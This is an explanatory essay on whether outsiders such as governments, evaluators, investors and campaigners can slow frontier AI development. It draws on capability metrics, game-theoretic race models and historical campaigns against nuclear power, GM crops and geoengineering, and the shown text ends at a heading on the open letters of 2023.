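# Can Outsiders, Including Blockchain Communities, Influence the Pace of Frontier AI Development?

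## What would it mean to change the pace of frontier AI, and who counts as an outsider?

Frontier AI means the most capable artificial intelligence systems in existence at a given time. The few companies that build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are called frontier labs. Their models write software, work on open problems in mathematics and help build the models that will replace them.

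In September 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote that the industry must improve its best systems more slowly. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction right. The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* names Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia and President Donald Trump among those who disagreed. Each of these men runs a lab, supplies one, or governs the country where most of the labs are based. Whether anyone else can change the pace depends on what the labs need from other people and on what "pace" means.

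### From one model to the next

A lab does several overlapping kinds of work between one model and the next. Researchers test changes to their methods in small experiments. Engineers put the changes that worked into a large training run, in which thousands of chips spend weeks or months adjusting the numbers that make up the model. Testers look for dangerous abilities and unintended behaviour. Finally, the lab releases the model, often in stages.

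OpenAI announced its flagship model in *GPT-6 Astra* in September 2026, crediting years of research on pretraining (learning from a vast body of data), reinforcement learning (practising tasks, with a reward for success) and alignment (making the model do what people intend). The model met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rules on dangerous capabilities. A limited set of organisations got Astra first, and subscribers and business customers were to follow within days. By mid-November OpenAI was selling a successor, which it presented in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

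Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that a release is the last of perhaps hundreds of decisions. Someone who first hears of a model at its launch has missed nearly all of them, including which training environments to filter, which tests to run and which incidents to class as minor.

Pace here means how fast the capability of the best existing systems rises, whether or not the public can use them. This differs from how often companies release products, because a company can use models in its own research before releasing them. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three models between July and October 2026 and had released none of them by early November, while its staff already used such models in their research.

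### What the work needs

A lab needs compute, the processing power that trains and runs models, and compute requires chips, data centres and electricity. The lab also needs skilled staff, capital, legal permission and public tolerance. Other people partly control each of these. Chip makers and utilities can refuse to supply a lab, staff can leave, and investors can withhold money. Legislators and judges can prohibit a lab's activities. Voters can deter politicians from backing a data centre or a permissive law by threatening to vote them out.

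Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by the news site The Information that Anthropic entered compute agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Legal permission, though, is currently easy to get in the United States. The Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves on safety, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

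How much would pressure on one input achieve? Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a report by researchers at Google DeepMind, break the growth into three factors. Better hardware gives about 1.5 times as much compute per dollar each year. Spending on hardware grows about 2.5 times a year. Algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that get the same result from less compute, adds a factor of at least 3. The three multiply:

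1.5 × 2.5 × 3 ≈ 11

They round this down to a tenfold yearly rise in "effective compute", the amount of computing it would take to match today's results with older methods. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, add a factor of 3 for improvements made after the main training run, which brings the yearly rise to more than thirtyfold. These factors are all rough. For algorithms alone, Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives an estimate of six, while others give three.

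Because these factors multiply, an outsider who restricts only one input, such as chips or money, would slow the growth of effective compute but not end it. On the DeepMind figures, if spending on hardware stopped growing, effective compute would still grow 4.5-fold a year (1.5 × 3). If the quantity of compute stopped growing, better methods would still multiply effective compute by 3 each year, though that factor would probably shrink over time because researchers need compute to test their ideas.

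Better methods come from staff and, increasingly, from AI, rather than from suppliers, banks or planning offices. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, spent 11 weeks in 2026 studying how much AI had sped up research at Anthropic. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the company's recent acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to help from AI.

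### Who counts as an outsider

An outsider is a person or body that holds no position in a lab with authority over its training and release decisions. Under this definition, a government is an outsider even if it can legally close a lab, because that power comes from the state and not from a position in the company. Insiders include executives, researchers, and the safety staff who test models for danger, make them behave as intended, or set conditions for training and release.

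Board members are insiders because the board runs the company. Investors are outsiders, often with considerable leverage, unless their investment comes with a board seat. Employees become outsiders when they leave. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, kept his knowledge but lost his inside access when he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused the labs of gambling with people's lives.

Evaluators are the hardest to classify as insiders or outsiders. An embedded evaluator comes from an independent body but works inside a lab, with access to its unreleased models and records. Amodei promised such testers permanent access at the level of an employee. METR's study was a separate and more limited arrangement, as Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish stressed in a statement that ETV Bharat reproduces, but it gives some idea of an embedded evaluator's position. METR saw internal data and interviewed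 about 15 employees. Anthropic kept the right to redact, though METR could tell readers about the redactions. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

It could also disagree in public. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts Anthropic's view that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Being able to publish that disagreement is different from being able to halt a training run. Rosenbacke and colleagues distinguish the ability to build, the ability to check and the authority to stop, and conclude that at most labs an outside checker can only ask, warn or publish. An embedded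 evaluator is therefore still an outsider, despite having an insider's view, unless its contract lets it veto a training run.

### Four things the press calls a slowdown

A pause in training is a deliberate stop to some or all of the training or research that raises capability. It slows development directly if it covers the work that drives progress, since a company can stop one kind of training run and continue with the rest.

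A release delay keeps a finished model from customers, but work on its successors may continue. The delay can reduce a company's revenue and protect the public from some danger without slowing development. If staff use the unreleased model to write code and run experiments for the next one, only people outside the lab have to wait for access.

Labs can also move people and chips from making models stronger to safety work, such as making them more reliable or easier to control. It is unclear whether this would slow AI development or speed it up. OpenAI lists alignment among the things that went into its best product, and a model that follows instructions better is also a more useful research assistant.

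Slower growth in compute can slow frontier AI development without halting it. Genewein and colleagues write that the largest training runs have grown about fourfold a year, or tenfold every 20 months. If they grew twofold a year, tenfold growth would take 40 months. Nobody would announce this slowdown as a pause, but over several years it could delay frontier AI more than a stop of a few weeks.

### How to measure pace

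The broadest measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines nearly 40 benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one score, according to *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* by the research institute Epoch AI. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, scored 162.5, the record before GPT-6 Astra appeared.

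Epoch AI's estimates of the recent rise in the best score fall between 14 and 16 points a year. One estimate is 14 points a year since September 2024. *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* gives about 15 since April 2024, up from about 8 before then, and the December 2025 version of *Machine Learning Trends* gives 15.5.

To measure an AI model's time horizon, METR records how long skilled people need for a set of tasks, mostly in software. It then fits a curve to the model's successes and failures to estimate the length of task at which the model should succeed half the time. For GPT-5 that was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. This is the time a skilled person would need, and a model usually finishes much faster. The horizon of the best models has doubled about every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

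The models became too capable for METR's tests to measure reliably. Since May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a notice that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. In November, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) state in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The models did far worse on work that calls for judgement than on code. When METR asked the models to design new evaluations, its employees found none of the results useful.

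METR's measure of AI time horizons is disputed. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statistician Fithian (2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 models and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for an AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold steps. A steady doubling time therefore need not mean steady progress. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses OpenAI's records of its own research work to argue that the horizon on real tasks is far shorter than METR's chart implies and grew much more slowly between June and October 2026. If he is right, the charts overstate how much progress a pause would delay.

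Training compute, the third common measure, describes what goes into a model and says little about what comes out.

Public data also leave out unreleased models. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's released models alone are compatible with a mostly constant rate of progress, but that the acceleration is clear when its unreleased models are included. With those models, METR estimates the rate at 1.9 times what it was before October 2025. Lorica notes that this estimate is uncertain, because other ways of analysing the benchmarks give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and adding other labs' models lowers it to 1.4.

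### What a two-week halt would cost

If every frontier lab stopped all work for two weeks, about as long as one of the training pauses of 2026, and then resumed where it had left off, the best score on Epoch's index would be slightly lower than otherwise. The loss would be 0.54 points (14 × 14/365) if the best score normally rises 14 points a year, and 0.61 if it rises 16. These are upper limits, because the loss would be smaller if one leading lab kept working or if researchers used the two weeks to plan better experiments.

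A difference of 0.6 points is too small to detect in the index. Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model, scores 153.99 in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and 153.06 in a later table, a 0.9-point change even though the model is the same. The 90% interval around Claude Fable 5's score is about 3 points either way. Record-setting models also arrive irregularly, with gaps of 23 to 61 days between GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5, so a two-week delay would not stand out from the usual variation. Even if the whole frontier were moving at METR's 1.9 times the old rate, the loss would be little more than one point.

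A year is another matter. It would cost 14 to 16 points, about the distance between Google's best model of March 2025 and OpenAI's best of March 2026. The same arithmetic works for the other measures:

| Measure | Recent growth | Loss from a two-week halt | Loss from a one-year halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 14–16 points a year | 0.5–0.6 points | 14–16 points |
| METR time horizon | doubles every 4 months | horizon about 8% shorter | horizon one eighth as long |
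| Compute of the largest training runs | fourfold a year | about 5% smaller | one quarter the size |

If the index stayed flat after a protest or a new law, that would be only weak evidence that the protest or law had slowed AI development. Nor does an unbroken trend after a short pause show that the pause failed. The index takes about ten weeks to rise by its own margin of error, so evidence of any shorter slowdown has to come from what people did.

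### Four tests for a claimed effect

1. Did an input or a decision change? Somebody must have lost chips, staff, money, permission or public support, or a lab must have decided differently about training. A chief executive who says he is worried has changed neither.
2. For how long? The length of the change sets an upper limit on its effect, at a little over one index point for each month in which the entire frontier stands still.
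3. Was the work displaced? A rival may do it, or a lab in another country, or the same lab later at higher speed. Displacement is hard to rule out when several companies race each other.
4. Would it have happened anyway? Companies postpone things for their own reasons, such as faulty models, late chips and security failures, and campaigners may then take the credit.

If a county refuses permission for a data centre after local protests, it changes an input to AI development, and the company might need nine months to find another site. If the company rents chips elsewhere in the meantime, it avoids most of that delay in its frontier work. The refusal also matters less if the power company could not have connected the first site until the following year, because the building would have had no power until then.

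## Why is a race between labs hard to slow?

A county that turns away a data centre slows one company at most, and that company's rivals carry on building. Rivals can also carry on when one lab decides to slow down by itself. That lab alone loses customers, staff and investment, while everybody benefits from the lower risk, including the rivals that kept going. The labs therefore face what economists call a collective-action problem, in which all of them may prefer an industry-wide slowdown but each may still have good reason not to go first.

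How hard it is for outsiders to slow a race between labs depends on why the labs are racing. Game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on other people's choices, helps distinguish the possible causes.

### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team draws a capability c at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

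The larger µ is, the more the race depends on skill rather than on cutting corners. The remaining variable, enmity (e), is how much a team minds losing. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, so when e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two labs have e = 1 and µ = 1, and neither knows how capable either of them is. Both start at full safety. If Lab A cuts its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by about 0.01, and winning is worth almost 1, so it gains about 0.01. But A would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases the cut adds a 0.01 risk of disaster, an average loss of 0.005. The gain is larger than the loss, so A has reason to make the cut, and so does Lab B. As safety falls, winning is worth less because the winner's AI is more likely to fail. Once safety reaches s = 0.5, neither lab gains from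 cutting it further.

This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither lab can gain by changing only its own choice. It carries a 50% chance of disaster and gives each lab an expected payoff of 0.25. If both had stayed at full safety, each would have had an expected payoff of 0.5. In general, labs that don't know anyone's capability, including their own, choose a safety level of s = µ/(en), or full safety if µ is at least en.

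Armstrong and colleagues also solve the cases in which each team knows its own capability, and in which every team knows everyone's. With µ = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each lab knows its own | All labs know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two labs, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Three labs, e = 1 | 67% | 75% | 75% |
| Two labs, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
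| Three labs, e = 0.5 | 33% | 63% | 53% |

Lower enmity always reduces the danger, and an extra team usually increases it. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and µ is high. This is because only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team seldom wins against many competitors.

A race is safest when labs know neither their own capabilities nor their rivals'. A lab that knows it is weak cuts corners on safety to compensate, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind cuts them to stay ahead. Ignorance was a fair assumption in 2013, when nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Labs can now read each other's benchmark scores, so it is more accurate to assume that they know their own capabilities, or everyone's.

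Under the same assumptions, suppose Lab A could bind itself to full safety, and Lab B knew it. B would not need to cut safety as much to win. Its best reply would be to raise its own safety to about 0.82, which would lower the chance of disaster to 12% and leave both labs better off than in the race. But A could then raise its payoff from 0.33 to 0.43 by secretly cutting its safety to about 0.7. B has to expect this, so it has little reason to believe a promise it cannot check.

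### Putting months on the race

The 2013 model has a finish line but doesn't track how long labs take to reach it. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) adds timing. In its model, three labs go through a takeoff period, which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab devotes a fixed share of its compute to making its models more capable. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the future value of all three. If none occurs, they compete for a commercial prize worth half the industry's final value, and arriving earlier improves a lab's odds of winning it.

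Most of the inputs are assumptions, and Gan presents them as an illustrative scenario, not an estimate. In this scenario, labs racing at full speed spend half their compute on this research, take 18 months and run a 75% risk of catastrophe. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

In this scenario a month of delay gives safety research time to catch up, and so reduces the total hazard. How large must the reduction be before a lab accepts the delay? If all the labs decided together, it would need to be only r, the value they lose by arriving a month later. A lab racing against N − 1 others demands far more:

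Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Here κ measures how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. The first term is N times r because each lab counts only its own share of the hazard that its speed adds. The second term comes from the contest, where a head start is worth a lot to the lab that gains it but nothing to the industry as a whole, because it takes the prize from another lab. With three labs, r at 0.25%, κ at 7.5% and π at one half, the racing lab's figure is 8.25%, which is 33 times the figure for a joint decision.

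The next table shows the consequences. Gan reports most of the figures, but the figures of 20 and 37 months follow from the paper's formula for arrival dates.

| Situation | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| One lab nearly stops, two race on | 35% at the other two | 20 months | 57% |
| Two labs race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
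| Four labs race | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| The prize's share of industry value halves | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| Each lab counts all the hazard it adds | 3% | 37 months | 33% |
| A common rule, with at most 12 months' delay | 8% | 30 months | 47% |
| A common rule with no such limit | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

One lab's near-total halt delays the frontier by only two months. This is much less encouraging than the two-lab example, because two labs are still racing each other. Shrinking the prize, holding labs responsible for more of the danger, or merging two of them would do more to slow the race. Extra safety work does not slow the labs. When Gan raises every lab's safety share from 5% to 25% of its compute, the risk falls to 54%, but the labs take compute from their customers and raise their research share to 75%. Gan therefore expects no slowdown from the White House accord of September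 2026, in which six companies promised safety controls and audits but accepted no limit on speed.

These results depend heavily on the inputs. Gan chose κ so that the labs would spend half their compute on research, which partly builds in the finding that the contest drives the race. With a 25% risk at full speed, the contest accounts on average for 44% of the difference in risk between racing and a common rule, compared with 65% in the main case. If the risk at full speed is below about 12%, labs would race at least that hard even with no prize to win. Surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5% to 10%, though for AI in general and not for a full-speed takeoff. If the risk at full speed is that low, shrinking the prize might do little.

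### What one company can do alone

Rosenbacke and colleagues reach a similar view of unilateral restraint without a formal model. A company that slows its own work while others continue may lose years of progress and its place at the frontier without making the world any safer. Investors add to the pressure because they have committed money for years ahead, expecting rapid progress.

They therefore propose starting with a step that would put a lab at little disadvantage in the race. The lab would publish who can stop a training run or a release, keep a record of its decisions, and report how long each new model took to build and how long independent testers took to check it. It would also state in advance which checks it must finish before its next major step. A contract giving an outsider the power to stop work would come later, and its limits on pace would take effect only after a set number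 of labs had signed.

Publication might make later promises easier to check, but it would not slow the race by itself, and Rosenbacke and colleagues do not claim that it would. In the terms of the 2013 model, most of what the lab would publish concerns its precautions, which are safer for rivals to know about than its capability. Build times are an exception because they reveal how fast the lab is moving. Three of the authors disclose that they work on tools for reviewing such decisions.

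### Rival countries

Even if every American lab slowed down, Chinese labs might not. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Amodei thinks this limits how far democracies can slow down, and that he considers a global agreement unlikely. The fear goes beyond lost sales, because if the first country to build sufficiently powerful AI could dominate all the others, coming second might be intolerable.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt both parts of this argument in *Against racing to AGI* (2025). (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI at least as good as the most competent people at every kind of thinking.) They doubt that a small lead would bring domination, because a country slightly behind would have AI almost as good. That country could also sabotage the leader's data centres, or steal the leader's model, since AI companies cannot yet keep out a determined state. They also cite a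 2025 study by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, which found that neither China's rhetoric nor its investment supported the idea that it was racing to AGI. That evidence is more than a year old and the field moves fast, so it cannot establish what China is doing now.

Grace (2022) argues in *Let's think about slowing down AI* that if the United States would slow down were it not for China, then China is in an excellent position to propose that both slow down. A shared danger gives both governments a reason to agree, though each would need evidence that the other was complying. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think inspectors could monitor the very large computing clusters that frontier training uses. Better algorithms would gradually weaken this check by letting smaller clusters do the same work. Governments can also act without a rival's consent, for example by restricting chip exports.

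### Open-weights developers

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that anyone can run or modify the model. An agreement among the leading labs would not bind these developers. Suppose the best of them is four months behind and every frontier lab stops for a year. If that developer keeps up its pace, it reaches the old frontier after four months and then moves past it. The year-long halt would then delay AI by four months, or about five points on Epoch's index, instead of a full year, or 14 to 16 points.

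That calculation probably understates the delay, because followers depend on leaders. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that catching up is easier than pushing the frontier forward, partly because a follower can train its model on the answers of a better one. If the leaders released nothing new, the follower would lose this help just as it reached the frontier, where progress is hardest. Grace suggests that labs could also publish less of the research that speeds up their rivals.

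In Gan's model, by contrast, publication can slow the race. If every lab published its findings immediately and in full, none could get ahead and each would bear the full hazard of its own research, so they would all slow to the pace a common rule would set. But real open-weights releases come after a delay, their makers keep some research private, and foreign rivals can use them too. They therefore do little to reduce the incentive to race, and they give anyone who wants to continue during a pause a model to start from.

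### Antitrust law

Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors that limit what customers can buy. Labs that agreed to delay better models might break this law, and even discussing a delay could be risky. Under the White House accord, companies will meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord does not cover the speed of development, but Gan cites a warning by the law firm Crowell & Moring that it may still raise antitrust concerns.

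Antitrust law leaves labs some room to coordinate. According to Justice Department guidance that Gan also cites, qualifying research ventures and standards bodies receive a "rule of reason" review, which weighs an arrangement's benefits against its harm to competition. Gan suggests keeping an agreement on the pace of research separate from anything about prices or output. They can't be fully separated, since slower research would delay products that customers are waiting for. In the model, slower research frees compute for existing customers, but without prices it cannot show whether those customers would gain overall.

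Antitrust law is mainly an obstacle to private agreements between labs. A lab that slows down on its own has made no agreement with its competitors, and labs don't need one if a legislature sets the same limit for all of them. The labs' fear of antitrust suits is therefore weak evidence that a slowdown is impossible, but it does give outsiders a reason to seek legislation.

### Is it really an arms race?

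So far we have assumed that a lab or country gains by racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from the prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is the better choice whatever the other side does. Each side gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0.

They then revise the numbers in stages. Racing raises the risk of catastrophe for everyone, so the payoff when both race falls to 1. The winner may not dominate, so racing alone brings 3 instead of 4. Cooperation also has benefits, such as joint safety research and a lower risk of war, so the payoff for mutual restraint rises to 5. The result is a stag hunt, a game in which each side does best by holding back if it expects the other to hold back too. If it expects the other to race, it should also race, because racing then brings 1 and holding back brings 0.

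The numbers only illustrate an ordering, and the conclusion depends on accepting each revision. The argument also applies better to countries than to companies. A government that doubts winning would bring world domination expects to gain less from the race, but a lab can earn a great deal from a few months' lead without world domination.

Grace illustrates the underlying disagreement with two versions of an arms race. In the first, a player loses 1 by building a weapon, and a player who builds alone takes 10 from the other. In the second, if anyone builds, there is also a 50% chance that everything is destroyed and each player loses 10. Building alone then has an expected value of −1, so a player should build only if the other will.

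If disaster is less likely, the game can become an arms race again. On Grace's numbers, this happens when the probability of disaster is below 45%, because building alone is then worthwhile. She notes that the AI researchers she surveyed gave a median of 5% to 10%, which would make racing rational. But extinction is surely more than ten times as bad as the cost of building. If it is counted as a loss of 100 instead of 10, the threshold falls to about 8%, which is inside the researchers' range. Whether AI is an arms race therefore depends on how likely disaster is and how much worse it would be than losing to a rival.

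Grace also gives a case in which a player should hold back even though its opponent is racing at full speed. Unsafe AI has only a 7% chance of causing doom, plus a 7% chance of leaving the world stuck with a mediocre future, and half the benefit of one side's safety work reaches the other side. The player does best by putting all its effort into safety and giving up any chance of winning, because this makes the likely winner's AI safer. Different inputs can change the answer, which is why she distrusts the quick conclusion that one must race.

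She also replies that people have held back valuable technologies before, including human cloning, geoengineering and nuclear energy. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Countries with different politics have adopted similar limits without a treaty, and China imprisoned a scientist who edited the genes of human babies. Stigma, professional norms and similar national laws can coordinate behaviour. These cases show that people sometimes give up profitable technologies, but they are weaker evidence that AI labs would stop, because few of those technologies attracted such large investments or helped their makers build the next version faster.

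### What an outsider could change

Outsiders can try to change the payoffs. Customers who switch easily between labs make it less valuable to be first. Courts that hold a lab liable for harm make the lab take more account of the danger it creates. Campaigners can change what labs and governments believe about the danger, which matters most for people near the point where racing stops looking worthwhile. Raising an official's estimate from 5% to 10% would cross the 8% threshold above, while raising it from 1% to 2% would not.

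The effect of information on a race depends more on its subject than on its amount. Labs can see from a public ranking how close their rivals are, which may encourage them to cut corners. But evidence that a rival is keeping its promise to slow down gives a lab a reason to keep its own. An evaluator with access to the rival's internal records could supply this evidence, if the rival could not remove the parts that matter.

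Enforcement has to make cheating unprofitable. In the two-lab example, Lab A gained about 0.09 by secretly breaking its promise of full safety. If inspectors caught every breach, a penalty slightly above 0.09 would deter it. If they caught half, the penalty would have to be about 0.19, and if they caught one in ten, it would have to exceed 0.9, nearly the full value of winning the race safely.

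## Have public campaigns slowed a technology before, and have they slowed AI?

Campaigners cannot fine a lab or inspect its records, so they have to persuade somebody who can, such as a legislature, regulator or court, or make a project so slow and expensive that its owner gives up. Opponents of nuclear power and genetically modified crops succeeded in some countries and failed in others.

### Nuclear power

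In 1958 Pacific Gas & Electric announced plans for a nuclear power plant at Bodega Bay, a fishing village north of San Francisco. *Firm Behavior and the Evolution of Activism* (Piazza and Perretti, 2019) describes how opponents first defended the scenery and then questioned whether the reactor was safe. By 1963 their association had grown from a dozen people to nearly 2,000, with a budget of $10,000, and the company cancelled the plant in 1964. Protesters at Seabrook, New Hampshire, mobilised after the federal regulator approved construction of a nuclear plant there in 1976. They attracted a great deal of press coverage, but the owners finished the plant in 1986 and it began operating in 1990.

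Piazza and Perretti counted 341 anti-nuclear protests reported in the New York Times between 1960 and 1995. By the mid-1990s, utilities had cancelled about half of their proposed reactors, and no new reactor came into service in the United States between 1996 and 2016. Protest was only one cause. Construction costs and inflation also rose, the economy slowed, and accidents at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania (1979) and Chernobyl in the Soviet Union (1986) frightened the public.

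The American decline seems to have begun before the accidents. American utilities have completed only two reactors begun after 1978, both in Georgia, according to *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), a case study by AI Impacts, the research group that Grace co-founded. AI Impacts puts more weight on regulation than on the accidents. Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much, partly because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission changed its rules during construction. AI Impacts is unsure whether activists deliberately caused this or whether the commission had little incentive to get reactors built.

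Two statistical studies suggest that opposition did contribute. *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020) finds that nuclear plants cost more to build in American states with stronger pro-environmental politics, while coal plants did not. Many environmentalists preferred coal at the time, so the pattern fits local opposition to nuclear power better than a general rise in building costs, though it is only a correlation. *The Impact of Social Activism on Corporate Nonmarket Performance* covers utilities from 1970 to 1995 and links protests to state commissions' decisions on whether a utility could earn a higher rate of return, so protesters could affect a utility's income through its regulators. The link was stronger if the protests were well organised, or if the commissioners or elected officials shared the protesters' politics.

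Anti-nuclear campaigners also had rich allies in the fossil-fuel industry, which feared competition from nuclear power. *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* (Makarin, Qian and Wang, 2024), a preliminary study, finds that growth in the number of nuclear plants fell immediately and permanently after Chernobyl, mainly in democracies. Fossil-fuel companies gave more to American congressional campaigns after the accident, and politicians who received their money became more likely to vote against nuclear power. In Britain, members of parliament sponsored by mining unions became more likely to speak against it.

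Reason's *Nuclear Energy Prevents Air Pollution and Saves Lives* reports an estimate that the reaction to Chernobyl kept nearly 400 reactors from being built. The estimate assumes that earlier trends would have continued, but American orders had collapsed years before the accident. Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* treats Chernobyl as one of several reasons for the industry's troubles, which fits that timing better.

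In other countries, the outcome depended heavily on who made the decision. In Italy's 1987 referendum, held after Chernobyl, the anti-nuclear side won 70–80% of the vote on each of three questions, and the country had closed all four of its plants by 1990. A later government planned new ones, but 94% of voters rejected them in 2011. In Germany, opposition to a single plant at Wyhl grew into a national movement that included the Green Party. Germany started building no new reactors after 1982 and closed its last ones in 2023. France also had large protests, but its government had launched its nuclear programme without a parliamentary debate, and the country now gets about 70% of its electricity from reactors. Piazza and Perretti note that the French, Japanese and Russian states financed or oversaw their nuclear industries and licensed reactors centrally. American utilities were private, and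 their opponents could use public hearings and rival authorities to obstruct them.

Where campaigners won, they held back reactor construction for decades, but much of it moved to other countries. In 2019, according to figures that Makarin and colleagues cite, only five of the 51 reactors under construction worldwide were in the United States or in Western and Central Europe. China was building reactors in four to six years. In the countries that turned away from nuclear power, coal and gas supplied some of the electricity that reactors would have produced. AI Impacts cites an estimate that closing half of Germany's reactors caused 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution. Utilities also kept old reactors running past their planned retirement. Makarin and colleagues find that these have more accidents, so some countries ended up with fewer but more dangerous reactors.

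### Genetically modified crops

British protests against genetically modified (GM) crops peaked in 1999 and then declined as the government retreated from plans to allow commercial growing, according to *If You Plant It, They Will Come*. The protesters benefited because the government's handling of BSE, or mad cow disease, had recently damaged trust in official assurances about food. In New Zealand, opponents tried and failed to make a temporary moratorium permanent, and the protests collapsed.

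Protest therefore declined in one country because the campaigners had won and in the other because they had lost. In American nuclear power, however, Piazza and Perretti find that local protest increased after a company cancelled a reactor and declined after it completed one. This is perhaps because cancelling one reactor left others to oppose, whereas the British government had backed away from commercial GM crops altogether. The size of a movement after a decision is thus a poor guide to whether it won.

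European governments stopped approving new GM crops in the late 1990s, and the rules were strict when approvals resumed. Food Online's *The European Parliament Approves The New Legislation On New Genomic Techniques (NGTs)* (2026) reports that these rules stayed in place for more than two decades, and that getting a plant approved could take over ten years and cost up to €10 million. Few companies would pay that much for a crop that individual countries might still ban.

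The European Union has loosened part of this regime. The Council of the EU's *Adoption of legislative acts following the European Parliament's second reading* (2026) records a vote on 17 June 2026 on plants produced with new genomic techniques, such as gene editing. Plants that most resemble older GM crops will still face tighter controls under the new law, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels*. ISAAA's *European Parliament Approves New Rules for Genomic Techniques in Agriculture* explains that member states may still ban farmers from growing these plants, and that the law applies only two years after it enters into force. A campaign that peaked in 1999 will thus still restrict European farmers in 2028. The campaign did much less to slow the technology itself, because farmers in the Americas planted GM crops on a vast scale.

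### Moratoria led by scientists

In 1974 a group of leading biologists asked their colleagues to stop certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, because they feared the experiments might create a dangerous microbe. In February 1975, researchers met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules. Grace notes that the resulting guidelines prohibited some experiments.

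This moratorium lasted less than a year and covered only part of the field. It needed no protests or new law because the people who would have done the experiments chose to stop. They also had a specific task to finish during the halt, agreeing on precautions. The public campaigns against reactors and GM crops had much longer-lasting effects, but they took years to succeed and had to overcome companies that wanted to continue.

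Outsiders can sometimes stop scientists quickly too. In 2021 Harvard researchers planned to fly a balloon over northern Sweden to test equipment for a later experiment in solar geoengineering, the idea of cooling the Earth by reflecting sunlight. The flight would have released no particles. The Saami Council, which represents Indigenous people in the region, joined Swedish environmental groups in an open letter against it. About a month later the project's advisory committee put the flight on hold, and it never took place.

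AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* values geoengineering at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by the middle of the century, and attributes the lack of progress to scientists and environmental groups who oppose even early experiments. That value was hypothetical, though, and would have gone to the world at large, and Harvard had no customers or investors for the technology. A start-up called Make Sunsets released reflective particles in Mexico in 2022, but each flight carried less than 10 grams of sulphur, far too little to replace a serious research programme.

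AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* argues that regulators can prevent an invention more easily than its spread. Inventing something requires capital, skilled people and a stable country, while copying it requires much less. This favours people who want to slow frontier AI, since only a few companies can extend the frontier. But the argument also implies that they should act early, because each finished model shows others what is possible.

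### The open letters of 2023

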